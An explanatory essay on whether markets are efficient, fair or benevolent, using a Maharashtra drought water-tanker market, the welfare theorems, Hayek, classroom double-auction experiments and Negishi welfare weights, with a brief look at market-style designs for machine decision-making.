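# Is a Market Benevolent or Merely Fair? How Markets Serve Their Participants' Goals, and Whether Machines Should Decide as Markets Do

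## What the question asks

A market is an institution in which people exchange goods and services, usually for money. Prices form from their separate offers, and nobody plans the overall distribution of goods. Writers have argued over the value of markets since at least the eighteenth century, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts in *Markets* (2013). Admirers tend to call markets efficient, fair, or good for everyone, and to use these descriptions interchangeably, but a market can have one of these properties and lack the others. The example of a drought shows the difference.

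### Water in Maharashtra

The 2026 monsoon came late and weak to the Indian state of Maharashtra. On 26 September the state government declared a drought in 265 subdistricts, and the chief minister called it the worst since 1972, The Indian Express reported in *To fetch a pail of water* (2026). Where taps and wells fail, households buy water from tankers, which fill up at a working well and sell by the load. In June, the price of a load in two neighbourhoods of the city of Pune rose from about ₹900 to between ₹1,200 and ₹1,500 within two days, according to Hindustan Times' *Tanker prices surge across Pune as wells run dry amid water cuts*. The operators said that nearby wells were drying up, so they were driving further and burning more diesel.

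Scarcity also brought in new supply. *Beed Drought Fuels Water Tanker Manufacturing Boom As Demand Surges* (Free Press Journal, 2026) reports that a tanker builder in Beed district who had seen almost no demand for two years took 25 orders in two months, at around ₹125,000 a tanker, and that workshops ran round the clock. Much the same happened in the 2019 drought. *In Drought-Hit Maharashtra's Marathwada, Business Booms For Water Tankers* (NDTV, 2019) quotes villagers as saying that the price of 5,000 litres had risen from ₹600 to ₹1,000. The number of tankers at work in the state reached 6,443, six times the year before. It is hard to say how much of that increase was due to price alone, because suppliers under state contract ran part of the fleet and gave their water away. Tankers only move water from places that still have some to places that have none, but that is worth a great deal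 to a village with a dry well.

But the poor had to find the money. Residents of Paithan, east of Pune, told ETV Bharat for *भीषण वास्तव* (2026, in Marathi) that they were paying ₹150 for a drum of water and ₹1,000 to ₹1,500 a month in all. The Indian Express interviewed a farm labourer in another district of the region who earned ₹300 a day. At her wage, a drum would cost half a day's pay, and a month's water three to five days' pay. The drought was also destroying jobs. The deputy head of one village in Beed told Down To Earth, for *Twin crises in a year* (2026), that almost half the residents had left to look for work elsewhere. So the price of water rose just as the people who most needed to buy it lost their income. Other buyers had no such trouble. *Tankers and the economy of thirst*, from People's Archive of Rural India, found that during an earlier drought in the same region, industries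 buying in bulk took the largest share of the tanker water sold in the town of Jalna.

People who agree on all the facts could still judge this way of sharing out water differently. One observer could call it efficient, since the water went to those who would pay most for it and the high price gave people a reason to build more tankers. Another could call it fair, if a driver quoted the same price to every house in the street, or unfair, because how much a family drank depended on what it earned. A third would want to know whether the water did the most good where it ended up, and would think of the labourer.

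### The terms

Economists have exact words for most of what happened here, and some of those words mean less than they seem to.

Satz (2010), in *What Do Markets Do?*, says a market requires enough exchanges for people to adjust their behaviour to what others do and what they expect others to do. The tanker trade of Pune meets this definition, but a woman selling her neighbour one bucket does not. Satz adds that every market depends on property rules, enforceable contracts and some trust, all of which governments do much to maintain. A price is what a buyer gives for a unit of the good, such as the ₹150 for a drum.

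A preference is a person's ranking of one outcome above another. A builder might prefer a drum of water to ₹200, and ₹500 to the drum. Utility is a number that represents such a ranking. If u is the builder's utility, then u(drum) is greater than u(₹200) exactly when he prefers the drum. Only the order of the numbers matters, so scores of 2 and 1 represent this choice as well as 200 and 1 do. A utility of 2 for the builder and 1 for the labourer therefore would not show that he is better off than she is, or that he wants the water more.

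An endowment is what a person owns before any trade, including the ability to work. When the drought began, some people in Paithan owned wells that still had water. A resident told ETV Bharat that such owners were keeping the water for their own needs and refusing others. The labourer's endowment was her ability to cut sugarcane.

A competitive equilibrium is a set of prices at which everyone buys what they most want within their budget and the amount demanded of each good equals the amount supplied. "Competitive" means, roughly, that there are many buyers and sellers and that none of them can set the price alone. The Mumbai water trade in June 2026 did not meet this definition. The secretary of a block of more than 120 flats told The Indian Express (*Running low*) that she had paid ₹4,500 for a tanker of the city's drinking water, up from ₹3,500 the summer before, and that she could get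 only one tanker when the building needed three. At ₹4,500 people wanted more water than was for sale, so it was not an equilibrium price.

Finally, an allocation is Pareto efficient if no change could make one person better off, by that person's own ranking, without making someone else worse off. In symbols, where uᵢ represents person i's ranking, an allocation x is Pareto efficient if there is no feasible allocation y such that uᵢ(y) ≥ uᵢ(x) for every person i and uᵢ(y) > uᵢ(x) for at least one.

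Suppose a tanker has one drum of water left. A builder wants it for mixing concrete and would pay up to ₹400. A labourer wants it for drinking and can pay at most ₹150. At a price of ₹200, only the builder buys, so demand equals supply. The result is Pareto efficient because taking the drum from him would make him worse off, and the labourer cannot pay enough to persuade him to sell it. Suppose instead that the labourer owns the drum from the start. If she would not give up her drinking water for the builder's ₹400, she keeps it, and that result is Pareto efficient too. The two cases differ only in the endowment, meaning who owns the drum at the start. Pareto efficiency gives no reason to prefer either outcome, although most people who hear the story find it easy to choose between them.

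Satz gives the harsher example of an economy with slavery, which can be Pareto efficient because any change in the distribution would make the slave owners worse off. Nobody takes that as an argument for slavery. She also quotes the economist Amartya Sen, who observes that a state of affairs can be Pareto optimal even when some people live in extreme misery and others in luxury, provided that the miserable can't be helped without making the rich worse off.

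Nearly every real policy has a loser, so economists often use a looser standard, named after Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks. A change passes if the winners could compensate the losers and still come out ahead. Nobody has to pay the compensation, so a new road can pass even if it ruins the shops along the old one. Everyday talk of efficiency often relies on a similar idea. The Conversation's *Drought and climate change are driving high water prices* explains that water trading in Australia's Murray–Darling river basin helps get limited supplies to the farmers who value them most. "Value" here has to mean what a farmer is willing to pay. That may be a decent measure of how useful the water is when comparing two irrigation businesses, but when comparing the builder and the labourer, willingness to pay also reflects how much money each has. The theorems that connect competitive equilibrium with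 efficiency concern Pareto's stricter standard, and they hold only under conditions that real markets partly meet.

A mechanism, meaning any procedure that settles who gets what, can be fair by treating people impartially in its rules or in the shares it produces. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Friedrich Hayek and Frank Knight, both defenders of free markets, held that only the framework of rules can be just, not the resulting incomes. Both kinds of complaint came up in Maharashtra. In 2019 locals complained to NDTV about the rules, saying that the same suppliers kept winning the state's tanker contracts. The state government maintained that it awarded them transparently. The objection that a rich household can wash its car while a poor one rations its drinking water is about shares, and it would stand even if officials had awarded every contract honestly. The formal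 tests of fairness draw finer distinctions among these complaints.

A benevolent mechanism picks outcomes by how much good they do the people affected, so greater need gets greater weight. Mumbai's city government did something close to this in June 2026, when it stopped the municipal supply to swimming pools and construction sites to save more water for essential needs, as AP's *Delayed rains bring water shortages to cities and uncertainty to farms* (2026) reports. Officials ranked uses of water by need, regardless of what users would have paid. But people queued for hours at the public distribution points. A domestic worker told AP that she waited two hours to collect ten litres, on top of her job and caring for her children. Queues let people get water without money, but they take time, and she had little to spare. Anyone who objects that pricing water hurts the poor has to compare it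 with other ways of sharing water, each of which also leaves some people worse off.

### Benevolent people and benevolent results

"Benevolent" ordinarily describes people, and applying it to markets can confuse what someone intends with what results. A well owner who lets neighbours draw water for free is a benevolent participant. The officials of the Pune Municipal Corporation, who run a free tanker service, are benevolent designers, if we take their purpose of helping people who lack water at face value. Their purpose doesn't settle whether the results are benevolent. In one part of the city, about 150 residents were on the waiting list for the free tanker, and some reportedly waited two to three days, according to Hindustan Times. A private driver who cares only about his takings may arrive the same afternoon. A kind driver who keeps to the old price of ₹900 and sells to whoever calls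 first may end up filling a swimming pool rather than helping someone who lacks water.

Motives can still change what a mechanism achieves. In *Currency Systems for Efficient and Equitable Exchange Among Selfish Agents*, Jonker, Dignum and Meyer (2008) modelled the planning of airport operations, where the parties perform tasks for one another and pay in a currency. They identified conditions under which this market gives efficient and equitable exchange among benevolent agents. Under the same rules and conditions, they found no guarantee of either with selfish agents. A proof that a market works well among benevolent agents therefore does not automatically apply to selfish ones.

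Adam Smith's best-known sentence is about this relation between motive and result. In *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), in the chapter *Of the Principle which gives Occasion to the Division of Labour*, he wrote that we get our dinner not "from the benevolence of the butcher, the brewer, or the baker" but because each of them is looking after himself. He explained a few lines earlier that a person in a civilised society needs the help of great multitudes at every moment, while a whole life is hardly long enough to make friends of a few. An offer of exchange can secure help on a scale that friendship cannot, because it gives strangers a reason to help.

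Smith claims that dinner does not depend on the tradesmen's kindness. He does not claim that they have none, or that self-interest always leads to good results. The offer he describes, "give me what I want and you shall have what you want", works for someone who has something the other person wants. Smith also discusses the beggar, who has nothing to offer. Charity provides the beggar's whole living, and he spends the money he is given on food, clothes or lodging as he needs them. Exchange is very useful to him, but only after somebody's benevolence has given him something to exchange.

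Hayek saw in Smith's account a deep insight into results that come from human action without human design. In a note to *The Moral Standing of the Market* (1985), Sen objects that it would be wrong to say nobody aims at any of these results. We presumably aimed at our dinner, even though the butcher did not. Sen finds it unremarkable that nobody designed the whole pattern. He thinks Smith's achievement was to show how a market coordinates different people's plans and lets those plans succeed. On this reading, a market serves aims that people bring to it, but gives little help to a household with an urgent aim and no money.

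### Two claims and the evidence for them

One claim to be tested is that markets combine people's preferences efficiently without guaranteeing good outcomes. A proof can establish that equilibrium prices lead to an efficient allocation under certain conditions, but observation is needed to tell whether a real market meets them. We need to check whether buyers know what they are buying, whether a sale harms third parties (for instance, when a borewell drains the neighbour's well), and whether a single seller controls the supply. Records of prices, quantities and shortages can help with this. One clear case of an efficient market with a bad outcome would be enough to show that markets don't guarantee good outcomes, but it wouldn't show how often bad outcomes occur, how bad they are, or whether another arrangement would have done better. For a water market, answering those questions requires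 data on who got water and what share of their income they spent on it, along with the same figures for places that rationed water by queue or by official order.

No such record can settle the whole dispute. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sen distinguished between defending markets by their consequences and defending them by rights that people already hold, such as the right to do as they like with their own property. Someone who defends the tanker trade purely by appeal to rights can read every figure from Beed without changing their mind, because their defence doesn't depend on outcomes. Arguments about the rights themselves can still persuade them, and so can the question of whether someone left thirsty under a strict system of property is free in any sense worth having.

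The other claim is that the volatility of markets, or how much their prices swing, makes them a dangerous model for machine decisions. *Markets and Computation* (Miller and Drexler, 1988) had suggested such a model, in which computer systems use trade and prices to combine many local decisions into behaviour that works for the whole, and researchers have since built programs that work this way. Josh Hall (2008) made a moral case for markets on a mailing list about artificial general intelligence (machines with abilities as broad as a person's). He wrote that the marketplace stands a good deal higher than the jungle on "the moral ladder", and he expected economic theory to describe future machines better than it describes people. His correspondent, Mark Waser, thought research on human and primate behaviour was a safer guide, and wanted to know how to make all the players nicer at once.

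The meaning of a price swing depends on its cause. In the southern Murray–Darling Basin, where irrigators trade water through a formal market, the price of a megalitre (a million litres) went as high as $970 in the 2019–20 season and later fell as low as $195, according to the Australian Water Association. The Conversation names changes in water supply as the main driver of prices there, and prices should rise in a drought and fall after rain. But the Association attributes the fall of 2020 to both well-timed rain and "market optimism" about the forecasts, which can be mistaken. In *Markets, mis-direction and motives*, Loch, Auricht and colleagues tested whether hoarding by traders had pushed up prices in the same basin. They thought speculation was likely but found no evidence of hoarding in the price or volume trends.

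Settling the claim about machines would require trials of the machines as well as evidence that separates price swings that follow events from swings that traders produce among themselves. Theory can help provide that evidence, as can laboratory markets, where the experimenter knows the right price. A program whose parts bid against one another may or may not share the instability of a market in water or shares. Researchers can find out by running it beside a program of another design on the same task and recording how often and how badly each goes wrong.

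## How prices turn many preferences into one allocation

Each household in Pune looked at the price a driver quoted and bought what water it could afford. Those separate purchases made up the city's allocation, and the households never met to decide who should have how much. Economists study this process in models small enough to work through by hand. The smallest useful one has two people and two goods.

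### Ann, Ben, bread and wool

Ann and Ben own 12 units of bread and 12 units of wool between them. Both like both goods, but Ann cares more about bread and Ben cares more about wool. Ann's utility from b units of bread and w units of wool is (2/3) ln b + (1/3) ln w, and Ben's utility from the same amounts is (1/3) ln b + (2/3) ln w. The natural logarithm, ln, rises more and more slowly, so each extra unit of either good adds less utility than the one before.

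Suppose Ann and Ben each start with an endowment of 6 units of bread and 6 units of wool. Only the ratio of the two prices matters, because doubling both prices would double what Ann earns as well as what she pays. So let a unit of wool cost one coin and a unit of bread cost p coins. Each person's endowment is then worth 6p + 6 coins, which is their budget. It is easiest to imagine them selling everything and buying back what they want, although in practice each would keep most of what they had.

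Ann gets the most utility from her budget when one more coin spent on bread would add as much utility as one more coin spent on wool. Extra bread adds utility at a rate of (2/3)/b per unit, so a coin's worth adds (2/3)/(pb). A coin's worth of wool adds (1/3)/w. These are equal when pb = 2w, so Ann spends twice as much on bread as on wool, or two thirds of her budget, whatever the price. Her budget is 6p + 6, so she demands (2/3)(6p + 6)/p, or 4 + 4/p, units of bread. Ben spends one third of his budget on bread and demands 2 + 2/p units.

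Together they want 6 + 6/p units of bread, and 12 exist. The difference, 6/p − 6, is the excess demand for bread. At a price of 2 coins they want 9 units, so 3 go unsold. At half a coin they want 18, 6 more than exist. Excess demand is zero only at p = 1, so the clearing price is 1 coin.

The wool market clears at the same price because each person plans to spend exactly what their endowment is worth. A surplus of one good therefore always goes with a shortage of equal value in the other. Economists call this Walras's law, after the nineteenth-century French economist Léon Walras. At a bread price of 2, for example, the 3 unsold units of bread are worth 6 coins, and Ann and Ben want 6 more units of wool than exist.

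At equal prices Ann buys 8 bread and 4 wool, and Ben buys 4 bread and 8 wool. In effect, Ann has swapped 2 units of wool for 2 of bread. Both are better off by their own rankings, since each started with 6 units of each good and likes the new bundle as much as 6.35 units of each. Ann needed to know only what she owned, what she liked and what bread cost, and didn't need to know that Ben preferred wool.

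If Ann instead starts with 9 units of each good and Ben with 3, and their tastes stay the same, Ann's budget is 9p + 9 and Ben's is 3p + 3. Together they demand 7 + 7/p units of bread. This equals the 12 units available when p = 7/5, so the ratio of the price of bread to the price of wool is 7 to 5.

| Endowments | Price of bread to wool | Ann ends with | Ben ends with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann 6 and 6, Ben 6 and 6 | 1 to 1 | 8 bread, 4 wool | 4 bread, 8 wool |
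| Ann 9 and 9, Ben 3 and 3 | 7 to 5 | 10.29 bread, 7.2 wool | 1.71 bread, 4.8 wool |

Bread now costs more because Ann, who prefers it, has more to spend. Nobody likes bread more than before, and the supply is the same. Ben still gains by selling 1.29 units of bread for 1.8 of wool. His new bundle is as good to him as 3.41 units of each good, up from 3. Ann's gain is proportionally much smaller, from 9 to 9.13. By this measure, trade helps Ben more, though he is poorer and still ends up with far less of both goods than he did under equal endowments. The outcomes under equal and unequal endowments are both Pareto efficient.

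With only two traders, Ann might refuse to trade at 7 to 5 and hold out for a better price. The model assumes that people take prices as given, so Ann and Ben are best read as two types of trader. A thousand Anns and a thousand Bens would face the same clearing prices, and no single trader could move them much.

### The two welfare theorems

Both of those outcomes are efficient by the first theorem of welfare economics, which states that every competitive equilibrium is Pareto efficient under certain conditions. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) groups these conditions under two headings. Markets must be complete, meaning that people can make every possible trade, including trades in future goods and in effects on third parties. They must also be perfectly competitive, meaning that trading costs nothing, everyone has the same information and nobody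 has market power. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that preferences must be stable. The usual proof also assumes that people always want a little more of something.

The proof is by contradiction. We start with an equilibrium and suppose that some other feasible allocation would make at least one person better off and nobody worse off.

1. Anyone who would be better off under the alternative could not have afforded that bundle at the equilibrium prices, or they would have bought it. So it costs more than their budget.
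2. For everyone else, the alternative bundle costs at least as much as their budget. If it cost less, they could have bought it and spent the change on something they wanted, ending up better off than they did in equilibrium. But they had already chosen the best bundle they could afford.
3. Adding these up, the alternative allocation costs more in total than all the budgets put together, and the budgets add up to the value of everything that people own.
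4. But a feasible allocation uses only goods that people own, so it cannot cost more than they are all worth. No such alternative exists.

In symbols, let p be the list of prices, eᵢ person i's endowment and yᵢ their bundle in the alternative. The first two steps give p·yᵢ ≥ p·eᵢ for everyone, with a strict inequality for at least one person, so Σp·yᵢ > Σp·eᵢ. But feasibility requires Σyᵢ ≤ Σeᵢ and therefore Σp·yᵢ ≤ Σp·eᵢ, which is a contradiction. With Ann and Ben at equal prices, anything Ann likes better than her 8 bread and 4 wool costs more than 12 coins, and anything Ben likes at least as well as his own bundle costs at least 12. Together the two bundles would cost more than 24 coins, but all the goods are worth only 24.

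The proof is short because it relies heavily on its conditions. "They would have bought it" is true only if the thing was for sale, the buyer knew what it was, and buying it would not have changed its price. The proof also requires that people care only about their own bundles. If Ben's loom kept Ann awake at night and she could not buy quiet, the first step would fail.

Even when those conditions hold, the proof shows that an equilibrium is efficient but does not show that people trading with one another will reach one.

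The second welfare theorem runs in the opposite direction. For any Pareto efficient allocation, there is some distribution of endowments from which a competitive market will reach it. This requires a further assumption, roughly that people prefer a mixture of goods to an extreme amount of one. Suppose Ann owns 9 units each of bread and wool and Ben owns 3 of each, and their government prefers the outcome of the equal case. It could move 3 units of each good from Ann to Ben. It could also move only 6 units of wool, which leaves Ann with 9 bread and 3 wool and Ben with 3 bread and 9 wool. Bread and wool then trade one for one, so Ann sells one loaf for one unit of wool, and she ends up with 8 bread and 4 wool while Ben has 4 bread and 8 wool. Both transfers work because they give each person an endowment worth as much, at the final prices, as the goods that person ends up with.

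The theorem seems to imply that people who dislike a market's outcome can change it by redistributing first and then letting people trade. Satz gives this reading in *What Do Markets Do?*, using the abolition of slave ownership as her example, and notes that arranging the redistribution is a separate problem. The difficulty is partly political and partly economic. The government must take the same amount of wool from Ann whatever she does. If it takes more the more she sells, she will sell less, and the outcome will not be the efficient one the government intended. Most people's most valuable endowment is their ability to work, which nobody can hand over. In practice governments tax earnings, which people can change by working less.

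### Knowledge that no planner holds

Anyone who knew both utility functions and both endowments could work out without prices that Ann should have 8 loaves, and give them to her. Friedrich Hayek's essay *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) explains why this doesn't scale up. He thought economists had made the problem look easier than it is by writing down all the preferences and resources as if somebody knew them all. In a real economy, each person knows a little, much of it about their own circumstances, and the problem is how to use knowledge that no one person has in full.

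Hayek was thinking mainly of knowledge of particular times and places, rather than scientific knowledge, which a government could obtain by hiring experts. A shipper, for example, knows which steamers are about to sail half empty, and an estate agent knows about an opportunity that may be gone next week. Statistics are a poor way to send such facts to a central office, because whoever compiles them has to lump together things that differ in location or quality, and the facts may be out of date by the time anyone acts on them. Hayek concluded that the person on the spot should decide. But that person also needs to know something about the rest of the economy, or their decisions will not fit with other people's.

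Prices supply it. In Hayek's example, tin becomes scarce, either because someone has found a new use for it or because a source of supply has failed. Users of tin don't need to know which. They use less because it costs more. Some switch to substitutes, whose prices then rise, so people who have never bought tin use less of the substitutes too. Thousands of people adjust in the right direction, although hardly any know the cause. Similarly, the tanker builder in Beed didn't need a survey of the district's wells to know that more tankers were worth building, because customers were ordering them.

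Hayek compares prices with a central plan, so his argument can succeed even if prices are never exactly right. The first welfare theorem, as Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield state it, assumes that all information is common knowledge. Hayek starts instead from the fact that it isn't, which is what makes his argument interesting.

A price leaves out a great deal, though, which is why it is so easy to use. A tanker driver who sees water rise to ₹1,500 a load learns that somebody will pay that much, but not whether the buyer is desperate or merely rich. With only the price to go on, the driver can take the water to whoever will pay most but can't tell where it would do the most good.

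Like the first theorem, Hayek's argument leaves open whether people who know only their own circumstances can find a clearing price when nobody calculates it for them. An experiment can test this.

### Vernon Smith's classrooms

In 1955 the economist Vernon Smith began running small markets with students, ten of which he described in *An Experimental Study of Competitive Market Behavior* (Smith, 1962). He divided each group at random into buyers and sellers and gave everyone a card with a number that only they could see. A buyer's number was the most they could pay for a unit of an imaginary commodity, and a seller's was the least they could accept. They were to treat the difference between their number and the price they traded at as profit. Any buyer or seller could raise a hand and call out an offer, and anyone on the other side could accept it. Economists call this a double auction, because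 buyers and sellers both name prices. After five or ten minutes, when offers no longer led to deals, Smith closed the market, then reopened it for another "day" with the same cards.

The first test had eleven buyers and eleven sellers. The cards on each side ran from $0.75 to $3.25 in steps of 25 cents, so the equilibrium was six trades at $2.00. None of the traders had the information to work this out. Over five periods the average price went from $1.80 to $1.86, $2.02, $2.03 and $2.03, and the number of trades was five, five, five, seven and six. Smith's measure of how far prices scattered around the equilibrium price fell from 11.8 per cent of that price in the first period to 3.5 per cent in the last.

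The same cards allowed other results. As Smith pointed out, the $3.25 buyer could have bought from the $3.25 seller, the $3.00 buyer from the $3.00 seller, and so on down the list, making eleven trades with no profit for anyone. In the six trades that theory predicts, the traders earn a total profit of $7.50.

In eight of the ten tests, prices moved strongly towards the prediction. In one of the two exceptions, every seller had the same card, $3.10, so the equilibrium price was also $3.10 and would leave sellers no profit. The sellers held out, and the price settled about 20 cents too high. It stayed there even when Smith reduced demand. He later repeated the design with real money, including five cents for each trade completed, and by the third period every unit sold at exactly $3.10. The students had apparently wanted some reward for trading.

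In the other exception, Smith changed the rules so that only sellers could call out prices, roughly as in a shop. This favoured the sellers in the first period, when five buyers paid between $2.69 and $2.80 although the equilibrium price was $2.25. Those buyers then saw the price fall to $2.00. Having been "badly fleeced", as Smith put it, they refused high offers from then on, and the average price stayed below equilibrium for the next three periods. When he let buyers call out prices again, the price moved back up, so who may call out prices affects the outcome even when everyone's cards are the same.

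Smith kept the cards fixed from one period to the next to give prices time to settle, which they rarely get in real markets. In one test, graduate students traded unusually close to the predicted price until he raised demand partway through. They then overshot the new equilibrium of $3.45, paying an average of $3.68 in the next period and $3.52 in the one after. His traders also could not buy in order to resell, and laboratory markets that allow this can produce bubbles.

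Ross Miller (2002) recounts in *Don't Let Your Robots Grow Up To Be Traders* that Smith came to call the ability of markets to combine private information the "Hayek Hypothesis". The classroom results support it in a simple form. Each trader knew one number, and together they found a price that depended on all of the numbers. Hayek's shipper has a harder job because his knowledge changes daily and may not reduce to a single number.

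### Traders who bid at random

To find out how clever the traders have to be, experimenters needed a way to score a whole market. If a buyer whose card reads v buys from a seller whose card reads c, the trade creates a surplus of v − c. The price p only divides this surplus between them, so the buyer gains v − p and the seller gains p − c. The efficiency of a laboratory market is the total surplus its traders achieve, as a percentage of the maximum possible. In Smith's first test, that maximum was $7.50.

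Gode and Sunder (1993), in *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, replaced the people in a double auction with computer programs that had no memory or strategy and made random bids and offers. Under the rules that *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency* sets out, a trade took place whenever a bid reached the lowest standing offer or an offer came down to the highest standing bid. Gode and Sunder imposed one restriction, that a program could not buy for more than its value or sell for less than its cost, and this was enough to bring efficiency close to 100 per cent. They concluded that the efficiency of a double auction comes largely from its structure, whatever the traders' motives or intelligence, and suggested that Adam Smith's invisible hand could produce collective rationality even from individual irrationality. Many others followed them, and in the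 bolder version of the claim, as LiCalzi and colleagues sum it up, a market can make up for the limited reasoning of its participants.

Random bidding does so well partly because no single trade can destroy value under the restriction. The buyer's value is always at least as high as the seller's cost. A buyer with a high value can also bid higher, so it tends to find a partner sooner than a buyer with a low one. But some of the success that Gode and Sunder credited to the market comes from the restriction. As Miller observes, a program that never accepts an immediate loss is rational in a limited sense. An ordinary auctioneer doesn't know what the goods are worth to each bidder and could not enforce such a rule, so the caution has to come from the traders. Still, the experiment shows that traders can need surprisingly little sense for a market to work well.

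It is enough only in simple markets. Miller reports that Dave Cliff and Janet Bruten found supply and demand curves for which random bidders did not converge on the equilibrium price. Miller's own experiments added time, using a design that he, Charles Plott and Vernon Smith had run with people in the 1970s. Six buyers and six sellers trade over two seasons, with higher demand in the second, and buyers may stock up in the first season for use in the second. If nobody did, the price would be $1.40 in the first season and $2.00 in the second. In equilibrium, buyers carry over 4 units and the price is $1.70 in both seasons.

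People learned to do this. Their efficiency was 92.6 per cent in the first run through the two seasons and between 95 and 100 per cent afterwards. The random programs averaged 87.7 per cent over 2,000 runs and never improved. They could not plan, so every program that was able to stock up did so. In a typical run they pushed the price above $2.00 in the first season, and it fell to around $1.34 at the start of the second. Miller then evened out demand between the seasons and gave each program a single unit to trade per season. Efficiency was 95.6 per cent with one season, 88.8 per cent with two and 83.2 per cent with twenty-five. The auction rules were the same throughout, so the loss came from the need to plan ahead, which the programs couldn't do.

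Miller thought that simple rules for shopping around and planning ahead would let a program trade as well as people in a market as predictable as this one. He was much less confident about markets where conditions keep changing.

### Two thousand classes

Most of the early evidence came from small studies, each with its own procedures. *Evidence of General Economic Principles of Bargaining and Trade* (Lin, Brown and colleagues, 2020) uses a much larger dataset, MobLab's records from 2013 to 2017. MobLab is an online platform that lecturers use to run economics experiments in class. The records include 9,023 observations of double auctions, from ten countries and regions. In the most common version, five buyers and five sellers could each trade up to three units, and theory predicted 13 trades at a price between 110 and 114.

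Prices behaved much as they had in Vernon Smith's experiments. Within a trading period, they started on average 15.3 per cent above equilibrium and ended 1.7 per cent above it. Students made about 10 per cent fewer trades than predicted. These results differed little between countries. The same study looked at the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other accepts or refuses. If the second player refuses, both get nothing. Offers in that game varied much more between countries than closing prices in the auctions did.

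Efficiency averaged 81.5 per cent, lower than the older experiments would suggest. Some very bad rounds pulled the average below the median. Most classes played for only one or two periods, and few students earned money for doing well. Extrapolating from the classes that played longer, Lin and colleagues estimated that efficiency would reach about 92 per cent by the seventh period, compared with 95.9 per cent in an earlier laboratory study. Nearly half of the lost surplus came from trades that would not have happened in equilibrium, in which a buyer with a low value or a seller with a high cost displaced a better-suited trader. The rest came from profitable trades that nobody made.

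In the records, the students' trading over a few minutes looks a lot like random bidding. After an unusually high price, the next price in a random market tends to be lower, because another price that high is unlikely. Successive price changes in such a market therefore have a correlation of about −0.5. The students' correlation was −0.46, whereas rival theories with more strategic traders predict zero or a positive number. But over several rounds, the students' range of prices narrowed, which would not happen with random bidders, because they don't learn.

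The results warrant some caution. The lecturers chose the set-ups and may have preferred ones that would illustrate the textbook result. Few designs gave one side nearly all the surplus, and markets of that kind are known to converge more slowly. Two members of the team hold stakes in MobLab, which one of them co-founded, although the data and code are public. The participants were all students, nearly all in rich countries.

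### What the efficiency score counts

A market that is "90 per cent efficient" obtains 90 per cent of the possible surplus, which doesn't mean it is 90 per cent as good as possible. *A classroom market experiment* reports data from 243 markets in which first-year students walked around a room and haggled in pairs, learning what others had paid only after trading had closed. Only 15 to 20 per cent of trades took place at the equilibrium price, yet the students obtained about 90 per cent of the possible surplus. That is more than in the average double auction on MobLab, but it doesn't show that haggling works better. The surplus lost through a mistake depends on the cards, so scores from different designs can't be compared directly.

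In about six in ten of these markets, students made too many trades. An example from the same paper shows why this lowers the score. Suppose five sellers have a cost of 10 and five have a cost of 30, while four buyers value the good at 40 and five value it at 20. In equilibrium, the five low-cost sellers sell to the four high-value buyers and one low-value buyer at a price of 20, for a surplus of 4 × 30 + 10 = 130. If one high-value buyer instead buys from a high-cost seller at a price of 35, and a second low-value buyer takes the low-cost unit this frees up, there are six trades, all profitable, but the surplus is only 120.

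Some students might still prefer the second outcome because one more seller and one more buyer gain something, which the efficiency score doesn't measure. The paper notes that the keen buyer could do better by everyone's standards if he bought at 20 and gave the expensive seller 10. Each would then gain 10, instead of the 5 each gained from trading at 35. This is a small example of the second welfare theorem, and it has the same weakness, since nothing in the market makes him give the money.

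Because the price cancels out of v − c, the score also does not depend on who gets the surplus. A market can score 100 per cent whether buyers or sellers take all of it. The score does not depend on why a card has a high number, either. The experimenter hands out the cards and adds up everyone's gains in money, counting each dollar equally whoever receives it, which is close to the Kaldor–Hicks test.

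Suppose the builder and the labourer from the drought traded under these rules, and supplying the last drum cost the driver ₹100. The builder would pay up to ₹400, so selling him the drum creates a surplus of ₹300 and scores 100 per cent. The labourer can pay at most ₹150, so selling it to her creates a surplus of ₹50 and scores 17 per cent. If somebody gave her ₹500 before the driver arrived, she might well bid ₹450. The driver would then sell her the drum, and under the same rules that sale would score 100 per cent.

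## Whose preferences count for more

The ₹500 that made the labourer the highest bidder gave her wish for water more influence over where the drum went, although she was no thirstier than before. In 1960 the economist Takashi Negishi worked out how much influence each person has in a competitive market.

### The sum that a market maximises

A social welfare function is a rule that combines everyone's utilities into one ranking of outcomes. A simple kind multiplies each person's utility by a number, their welfare weight, and adds up the results. Negishi (1960), in *Welfare Economics and Existence of an Equilibrium for a Competitive Economy*, showed that a competitive equilibrium maximises a sum of this kind. Each person's weight is the inverse of their marginal utility of income, the extra utility they would get from one more unit of income. His proof assumes that more goods always add utility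 but never at an increasing rate, and that a firm that doubles its inputs at most doubles its output.

When Ann starts with 9 units each of bread and wool and Ben with 3 of each, bread costs 1.4 coins and wool 1 coin in equilibrium, so Ann's budget is 21.6 coins and Ben's is 7.2. With their logarithmic utilities, an extra coin adds 1/21.6 to Ann's utility and 1/7.2 to Ben's. The weights are the inverses of these amounts, scaled to add up to 1, which gives 3/4 for Ann and 1/4 for Ben.

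These weights reproduce the amounts Ann and Ben bought in the market. In the weighted sum, the logarithm of Ann's bread has a coefficient of 3/4 × 2/3 = 1/2, and that of Ben's bread has 1/4 × 1/3 = 1/12. The sum is largest when they divide the bread in the ratio of these coefficients, 6 to 1, which gives Ann 10.29 units and Ben 1.71. For wool, the coefficients are 1/4 and 1/6, so Ann gets 7.2 units and Ben 4.8.

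The person who would gain less from a coin gets the larger weight. A coin would give Ben three times as much utility as it would give Ann, so moving one from her to him would raise the unweighted sum of their utilities, but the market leaves it with her. For the market outcome to maximise a weighted sum, moving a coin between them must not raise that sum, so Ann's utility has to count three times as heavily as Ben's.

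Negishi's proof adjusts the weights until each person's bundle costs as much as their endowment is worth. With equal weights, the sum is largest when Ann has 8 bread and 4 wool and Ben has 4 bread and 8 wool. Bread and wool then have the same price, and each bundle costs 12 coins. But Ann's endowment is worth 18 coins and Ben's only 6, so she has 6 coins left over and he has overspent by 6. We therefore raise her weight and lower his until both budgets balance, which happens at 3/4 and 1/4.

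Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield write that someone who starts with little has a low weight in what the market maximises. For Ann and Ben, the weights are their shares of total wealth. According to *Approximating Competitive Equilibrium by Nash Welfare* (2024), a similar rule holds more widely. If people have fixed budgets and utilities that double whenever their bundle of goods doubles, the equilibrium maximises the sum of the logarithms of their utilities, with each logarithm multiplied by that person's budget.

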